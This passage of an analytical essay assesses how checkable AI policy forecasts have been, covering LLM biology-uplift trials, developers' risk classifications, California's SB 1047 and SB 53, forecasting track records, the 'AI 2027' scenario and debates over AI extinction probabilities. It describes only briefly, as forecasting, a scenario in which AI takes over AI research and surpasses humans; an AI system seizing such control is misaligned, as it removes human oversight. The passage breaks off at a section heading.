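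RAND then tested the idea. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, recruited researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios for up to seven weeks. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two also had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Three further teams, with different backgrounds, also had LLMs. Eight specialists graded each plan from 1 to 9 on its biology and on its practicality, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two as:

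viability = √(biology score × practicality score)

A plan with perfect biology that nobody could carry out (9 and 1) therefore scores 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The plans made with LLMs were not significantly more viable than those made without them.

Alstott and Alstott's own employer could both be right, though their claims, made within half a year of each other, seem to conflict. A model can assist an attacker, as Alstott said, and still add nothing to what the attacker could find online, which is what Mouton and colleagues measured. But senators who heard Alstott's claim could easily have taken it to mean that AI had already raised the danger.

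The experiment was also small, with only four teams working without an LLM. Walsh (2024) points out that a team with long experience of LLMs, which RAND added partway through, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding ordinary teams. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had an LLM. Mouton and colleagues said that they had tested models from summer 2023 and had not measured how far those models were from being useful.

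### From paper to the laboratory

In a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that model stages of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. The staff who graded the work didn't know who had used an LLM.

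Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. So few people in either group succeeded that the result is only weak evidence against the 2023 warnings, though opponents of AI rules could quote it as a refutation. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

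So a null result had a 64% chance of appearing even if LLMs doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if they made no difference. An official who had thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at around 40% afterwards, because 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40. The trial gives stronger evidence against larger effects. The same calculation lowers the chance of a tripling from 50% to about 22%.

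Partial progress also favoured the LLM group. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group had completed 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also built a model of all the tasks together and used it to estimate that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both slight harm and a substantial boost.

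LLMs of roughly the same generation helped people much more with biology problems on a computer than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

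The 2023 warning was ambiguous, so it is unclear which of these trials tests it. Amodei spoke of missing knowledge, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured, but he also said that more people would have the technical capability for a large attack, which is closer to what the laboratory trial measured. Even the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining all the steps together. Researchers can't run the complete test, because that would mean helping volunteers make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and safety tests secret, and that the law often forbids testing. An official without a security clearance therefore has to rely on what others choose to tell her.

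Specialists still draw opposite conclusions from the published evidence on AI and biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user, and that safety tests have been falsely reassuring because they exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill. Their evidence is conversations in which the models gave accurate instructions, so it doesn't show that a novice could have followed them. Hooker and co-authors, several of them at the AI company Cohere, reviewed the existing studies, found many of them speculative or weak in method, and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. RAND has published or employed people on several sides of the question, so it is hard to say what would count as its record.

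### Was the deadline met?

The closest thing to a test of Amodei's forecast is how developers classify the risks of their models. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It had already treated Mythos 5 the same way. Meaningful help is less than supplying everything that is missing, but Amodei had spoken only of a substantial risk, so on a generous reading his forecast came true roughly on time.

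However, Anthropic itself made the forecast, defined the risk class, ran the tests and announced the result. OpenAI was in the same position. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk class, which covers help to novices. The forecast came true a month later, when OpenAI itself decided to put its ChatGPT agent in that class as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged there.

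By 2026 the argument had shifted to a higher threshold, which covered help with novel weapons. Anthropic judged that neither model reached it, but said this was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 and found that the decision depended mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people. These tests are slow and expensive, so outsiders will find them hard to repeat.

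The absence of an AI-assisted attack doesn't prove the warnings wrong either. Luca Righetti of GovAI has estimated the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI made many more science graduates capable of an attack. That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, so it matters a great deal which figure is right. Yet the chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.6% on the lower figure and 97.0% on the higher one. It would take about 80 years without one to halve the odds that the higher figure is correct.

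The warning may also have helped to prevent what it described. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that their estimates fell back close to 0.3% with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. If the experts are right, there would be about as many epidemics if people heeded a correct warning as if the warning had been false.

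RAND's more recent advice would be even harder to prove wrong. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that sets out nine ways to reduce the risk. RAND considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists and companies develop the right safeguards. That is sensible, and some of the nine measures may be worth adopting, but the claim would be consistent with either outcome, since a catastrophe could always be attributed to not having the right safeguards.

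### The warning about California's laws

Opponents of AI safety laws make forecasts too. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the model down. That month Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify) because people would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off.

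Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Kwon and Li had predicted what would happen if it became law, so the veto left their predictions untested. Companies that stayed in California in 2025 are not evidence against Kwon's prediction, and the continued release of open models is not evidence against Li's. The industry's later growth doesn't vindicate the bill's opponents either, because that growth might also have happened under the law.

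When a bill is vetoed, its supporters' predictions about what would happen without it are easier to test than its opponents' predictions about what it would do. Some people supported SB 1047 because they feared a catastrophe without it, and since it was vetoed, their forecast can in principle be tested. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that they were wrong, just as a few years without an epidemic are weak evidence that the risk of one is low.

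Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown rule and does not require audits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have so far kept their headquarters in California. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 under both its own voluntary policy and a compliance framework it wrote for the new law.

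The big developers have stayed under SB 53, which is some evidence against anyone who said that any state safety law would drive companies out. It is very weak evidence against the critics of SB 1047, who objected mainly to duties that SB 53 leaves out. Suppose there was a 95% chance that the big developers would stay under the milder law if Kwon was right about SB 1047, and a 99% chance if Kwon was wrong. Their staying then hardly changes the odds that Kwon was right, but if several of them had left over a law this mild, that would have strongly supported Kwon.

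Headquarters are also a crude measure, because a law could harm California by leading founders to start companies in Texas instead, or not at all, and nobody keeps a list of those cases. A fall in open releases would be ambiguous too, since a company may stop giving its models away to protect its revenue or out of fear of misuse, regardless of California's laws.

Readers could check parts of the critics' reasoning against the bill without waiting for any outcome. SB 1047 would have applied to companies that did business in California wherever they were based, so a developer that moved to another state would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. By the time Li's article appeared, Wiener had already amended the shutdown rule to cover only copies under the developer's own control, so it did not require anyone to switch off a model on somebody else's computer.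 Li could still have argued that the rule would scare people off.

### What can be scored instead

The same approach works for safety warnings. An adviser who says that a policy will prevent a catastrophe, or ruin an industry, usually has a chain of events in mind. Evaluators can often check whether the early events happened, even if they can never check the final one.

People who predict the effect of a law almost never get as clear an answer as those who forecast the result of the laboratory trial. While that result was still secret, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions) to predict it. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks. The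 superforecasters said 16% and the virologists said 40%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small and this was one trial, so the results are weak evidence about which profession forecasts best. But most respondents had guessed too high, and 65 of the 77 learned the true result in a follow-up survey three months later.

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. Participants in the study of safeguards thought that the worrying LLM abilities wouldn't appear before 2030, but some had already appeared. Together, these errors suggest that specialists underestimated how well LLMs would do on tests and overestimated how much that would help beginners in the lab. An official learns more about where to discount expert opinion from these errors than from years without an attack.

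An early link is only worth scoring if it bears on the outcome, and advisers can say how much they think it does. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 5% of the others. The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After the real result, it fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents considered the trial relevant but far from decisive, and they went on record before anyone had repeated it. They also expect the LLM group's success rate to reach 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so another trial could prove them wrong.

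An adviser could give two forecasts for a bill, one if it becomes law and one if it fails. Only one will be scored, but the adviser doesn't know which, and so has a reason to take care over both. If Kwon had also forecast how many developers would leave California after a veto, we could at least score that half of the comparison. Each forecast should also name the version of the bill, since legislators may amend it.

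| The warning | A version that someone could score |
|---|---|
| AI will help novices make biological weapons | The chance that, in a repeat of the 2025 trial by the end of 2027, the LLM group succeeds at least three times as often as the other group |
| Safeguards on AI models will keep the risk down | The chance that independent testers get past a named model's biology safeguards within 100 hours of trying |
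| A state safety law will drive companies out | The number of developers covered by the law that move their headquarters out of the state within two years, if it passes and if it fails |
| A state safety law will end open models | The number of models above a stated size that American companies release for download in the following year, if it passes and if it fails |

As with Castro's predictions about the EU's AI Act, an adviser could get all four of these questions right and still weigh the harms badly. But each question has a date and an answer that both sides would have to accept, and advisers who disagree about a bill could give their numerical forecasts on the same day.

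## How accurate have their checkable forecasts been?

Philip Tetlock, whose study Kahneman and Klein discussed, collected numerical forecasts from political experts for about twenty years, starting in the 1980s. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, for example whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did hardly better than someone who gave each answer the same chance, and simple rules that projected recent trends did better than they did. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, more overconfident than the rest.

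### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff could add dated predictions to each grant they recommended. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions up to March 2022. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false, with an average Brier score of 0.217, against 0.250 for always saying 50%. Split into calibration error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty, the score is:

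0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Prieto gives the total and the resolution. The uncertainty term is 0.250 because 382 of the 743 predictions, or 51%, came true, and the calibration error follows by subtraction. It is very small, as the full results show:

| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
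| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The resolution is much less impressive, since the maximum for these questions is about 0.25. A forecaster who could only sort events into two equal groups, one where 69% happened and another where 31% did, would have about the same resolution. Luke Muehlhauser, then a colleague of Prieto's, suggested that this is because people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but have to research each question to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. They spent far longer on the grants, so the score may understate how well they judged them. Still, resolution matters more than calibration for assessing whether a funder can pick projects that will succeed.

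Prieto compares the result with the scores of two other groups. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting tournament of Tetlock's, scored 0.21, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions and could revise their answers as news came in, while Open Philanthropy's staff forecast once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of who is better at forecasting.

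Staff were clearly overconfident above 90%, where only five of eight predictions came true. With so few predictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 83% by Prieto's method. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. If each event had really had a 95% chance, three or more of the eight would fail to happen less than 1% of the time, unless several failures had a common cause, such as one grantee in trouble. Prieto advises staff to lower their probabilities when they feel almost certain. The error did little harm to the overall score because staff so rarely went above 90%.

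### What the grant scores leave out

The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, because that person was the grantee's main contact. Prieto acknowledges that staff could have read ambiguous results in their own favour without noticing. Staff had also not yet scored 487 of the 1,345 predictions that were due, mostly because they waited until a grant came up for renewal. They gave up on another 115, some of which were too vague or too much work to check. To erase the staff's advantage over assigning 50% to every prediction, the overdue predictions would have to average a Brier score of about 0.30, clearly worse than guessing, which is possible but would be surprising.

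Staff also chose what to predict. Their forecasts for distant dates were about as accurate as those for near ones, although distant events are normally harder to predict. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

A larger limitation is that most of these predictions are about what a grantee will do. Staff predicted that one grantee would hire analysts within three months and that a trusted expert would think well of another's work. In one case they gave an 80% chance that they would want to renew the grant. A think tank could meet such predictions and still recommend a harmful law. Prieto writes that the funder may never learn whether a grant caused a success, but can at least check whether its predictions came true. The review also covers all the funder's causes, including farm animals and vaccines, and gives no separate score for AI. In about a quarter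 of the cause areas, the forecasts scored no better than giving every prediction a 50% chance.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, has a smaller, similar-looking record. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results. Events they called likely happened slightly less often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened slightly more often. For example, where their forecasts averaged 17%, the events happened 25% of the time. GiveWell gives no Brier score, so readers can't compare its resolution with Open Philanthropy's.

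GiveWell found that its researchers and the groups they fund tend to expect things to happen too soon. In 2022 the researchers gave a 60% chance that GiveWell's estimate of a water-treatment programme's cost-effectiveness would meet a target by April 2023. By then they had too little new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast. GiveWell has since posted some of its forecasts on Metaculus, where outsiders can predict the same results. If outsiders did as well as the staff, that would suggest inside knowledge adds little to the staff's forecasts.

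In June 2026, the copy of Prieto's review on Coefficient Giving's website still had the 2022 figures. Only 13% of staff predictions were due four or more years after they were made, so over a thousand more must have come due since 2022. Scoring those could more than double the number of scored predictions.

### The existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to forecast events that they mostly couldn't influence, whereas grant officers partly control the events they predict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed about the risks would change one another's minds.

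Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had put on four results in AI:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
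| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But these four results are not independent, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all of them.

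The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI may simply reflect optimism about their own technology that happened to be right.

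Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very basic rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the four AI results. Still, the finding resembles Tetlock's, and it suggests a simple check on any adviser, whether their forecasts are more accurate than extending the trend of the last few years.

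Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the field. People err in different directions, so many of their mistakes cancel out. The medians probably did better than the rule of predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they didn't beat the trend line. An official with probabilities from ten advisers will usually do better using the median than relying on the adviser she finds most impressive.

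The tournament's most important result for AI policy is that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks up to 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. So an official can't dismiss the risk that AI threatens humanity's survival on the grounds that superforecasters have good records and rate it low. People who are alarmed can't appeal to their own accuracy either.

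Thirty-eight questions on mixed subjects aren't enough to rule out a link. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Specialists gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Did forecasters learn?

The respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 were more alarmed. Half of the 421 expected machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They were also close on machine-learning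 research tasks, but they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where AI scored 82%.

They did worse outside the laboratory. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Governance advice depends heavily on guesses like these about how businesses and voters will react. As in the tournament, beliefs about the longer run made little difference to accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

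AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasters had predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solved one of the Millennium problems. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

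AI company leaders came out of the comparison fairly well. Todd finds that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. An official who had ignored them because they had a product to sell would have ended up with a less accurate picture of AI progress than one who had believed them and added a year. Goldman's advice to look for interests is still sound, but an interest shows only which way someone may lean. (Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.)

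Some published forecasts don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, grades its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. It deserves credit for publishing the misses. But without probabilities, readers can't tell how bold the predictions were, so a 48% rate of full hits could reflect either good or poor forecasting.

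### How "AI 2027" has done so far

The AI Futures Project, a small American think tank, has made unusually detailed forecasts about AI. In April it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI at a fictional company called OpenBrain takes over coding and then AI research in 2027, and soon far surpasses human ability. The writers said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers and dates.

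Part of the *AI 2027* team's credibility came from an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the project, published in 2021. It predicted the course of AI year by year up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of those years. That is impressive, although the assessment comes from the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. People also remember the essay because it turned out well, and many other 2021 essays about the future of AI have been forgotten.

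The new scenario depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors thought the most likely single year, but their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were later. Many readers missed this and thought they expected AGI in 2027. The most likely year can come before the median when the possible dates stretch far into the future. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, and each later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive after it. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means they saw about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. Progress a little slower than the scenario would therefore be what they expected, and wouldn't count against them.

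The authors have graded the scenario by working out how fast each measure moved compared with the story, where 100% means on schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised it to between 70% and 90%. Some of the individual results were:

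| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of real software problems by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
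| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | OpenAI and Anthropic could not |

The overall percentages depend a good deal on how the authors calculated them. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power. The authors thought these were less informative, so they averaged by category, which lowered the result from 75% to 65%. For the August figure they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had been well ahead of reality, so part of the improvement may come from changing the list. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete ran at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error. Each of these choices is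 defensible, and the authors explain them openly, but independent graders could have reached a noticeably different number.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's authors themselves estimated that the speed-up AI gives to research on AI software had reached only 17% of the level they predicted. The rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up, so it matters more than a benchmark. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that the models are useful in practice. But customers may pay for AI even if it does little to speed up AI research.

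The scenario's forecasts were broadly better on technology than on the behaviour of governments, security departments and voters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the early-2026 chapter, on AI taking over coding, to be very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously, to be more of a miss. The largest error was about public concern over AI, which rose less than predicted, though the authors wonder whether they chose a bad survey question to measure it. A government that asks the authors whether to negotiate with China needs forecasts of political behaviour at least as much as forecasts of technology.

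### Moving dates

Critics have also complained that the project's dates keep changing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists median dates for AGI from Kokotajlo and from Eli Lifland, another co-author:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
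| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Since then they have moved in the other direction. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for full coding automation, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was still January 2030, with a 10% chance that full automation would take until at least 2070.

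In August the authors wrote that they felt somewhat more confident because three ways of calculating the date had given similar answers. Less than three months later METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets. The agreement between the three methods was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them.

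All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown.

Forecasters should revise when they learn something new, and doing so promptly improves their Brier scores. Revisions that all went the same way would be suspicious, because a forecaster who knows her estimate will be earlier next year should make it earlier now. Kokotajlo's estimates moved later for a year and then earlier, and the evidence did change. But the swings are a useful measure of how uncertain these dates are. Between January 2025 and January 2026 his median moved by about three and a half years, so a government that had fixed its plans to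 the date in either month would have had to start again.

Others think the latest revision goes too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that such AI would quickly beat experts at everything else, which may require data from outside the laboratory. He also suspects that Anthropic's greater computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says that many of those now revising should have done so months ago.

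Somebody should be able to score all three views by January 2028, though not easily. The project's test for a superhuman AI researcher is whether a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world without AI. No company will have to make that choice, so the answer will depend on somebody's judgement of what a company would do. The forecast also assumes that companies won't agree to slow down because of the warning, so it won't apply if they do. A forecast of how many researchers Anthropic employs at the end of 2027 would be a cruder measure, but anyone could check it.

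### Forecasts made decades ahead

AI policy often rests on predictions that reach well beyond 2027. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurately people have forecast events at least ten years ahead. He concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from old forecasts.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel later reviewed the list, and Richard Albright published its verdicts in 2002. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

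Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are hard to score, first because some of the wording is vague. They expected "some control of weather and/or climate", and a judge could count seeding clouds with chemicals as a success or dismiss it as trivial. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check because the data were lost or never collected. Kahn and Wiener also gave no probabilities. They were badly overconfident if "very likely" meant 90%, but much less so if it meant 60%.

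Muehlhauser adds that we usually can't tell how hard the questions were. By 1967, computers had been improving rapidly for twenty years, and an ordinary engineer who assumed this would continue might have done as well as Kahn and Wiener. People who score old forecasts rarely have the kind of data that the tournament's organisers collected to test participants against simple rules.

His other reasons limit what we could learn even from a good score. Forecasters in the past often had little incentive to be accurate, since striking predictions sell more books than careful ones. Very few studies show why some forecasters did better than others. Methods have also changed, so a poor result from the 1960s may not apply to people who now train in calibration and give probabilities. That removes a reason to distrust present-day forecasters, but we would still need a reason to trust them.

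### Should risk probabilities guide policy?

Some advisers give probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't act on such figures. They say a probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents, from an accepted theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path, or from personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so only judgement remains, and they think a number makes that judgement look more rigorous than it is.

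Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record can validate an estimate of extinction risk, because scoring hardly penalizes mistakes about very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million. She has overstated the risk ten-thousandfold, but each time nothing happens, her Brier penalty is only 0.01² = 0.0001, too small to notice among ordinary questions. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The later finding that short-range accuracy does not correlate with these beliefs strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

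Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may build should justify the restriction with reasons those people could accept even if they don't share the experts' hunches. They therefore favour policies that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates, such as strengthening society's defences against misuse.

One reply is that officials have to judge the risk even if they refuse to state it. A legislature that rejects a burdensome safety rule is acting as if the risk is below some level, and without a number nobody can ask whether that level is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works well for measures that have few downsides and help in any case, but less well for a pause in AI development. A pause might be worth its enormous downsides if the risk is 20%, and plainly isn't if the risk is one in a million.

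Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's article. He argued that saying "20%" conveys a belief more clearly than saying "fairly unlikely", without implying that the speaker has measured anything, and that some forecasters are well calibrated across many one-off events. He is right about elections and wars, where forecasters can collect hundreds of results. But those results come from questions whose outcomes are known, and they can't show that the same people are calibrated about extinction.

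A third reply is that, although nobody can score the final probability, forecasters can look for nearer events that should change it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would move their estimates the most. They found some, but neither group changed its mind much during the study, and they expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Several such answers might narrow it further, but an official who waits for them will probably still have advisers in 2030 who differ by a factor of a hundred.

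## Was Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI a mistake, and what would that show?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction yet, so people who doubt an adviser's judgement often point to a big decision instead. Critics of Open Philanthropy point to the $30 million grant it recommended in March 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Some critics think nobody involved should have a say in AI safety again, while at least one defender thinks the grant is probably the best Open Philanthropy has made.

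### What the money was for

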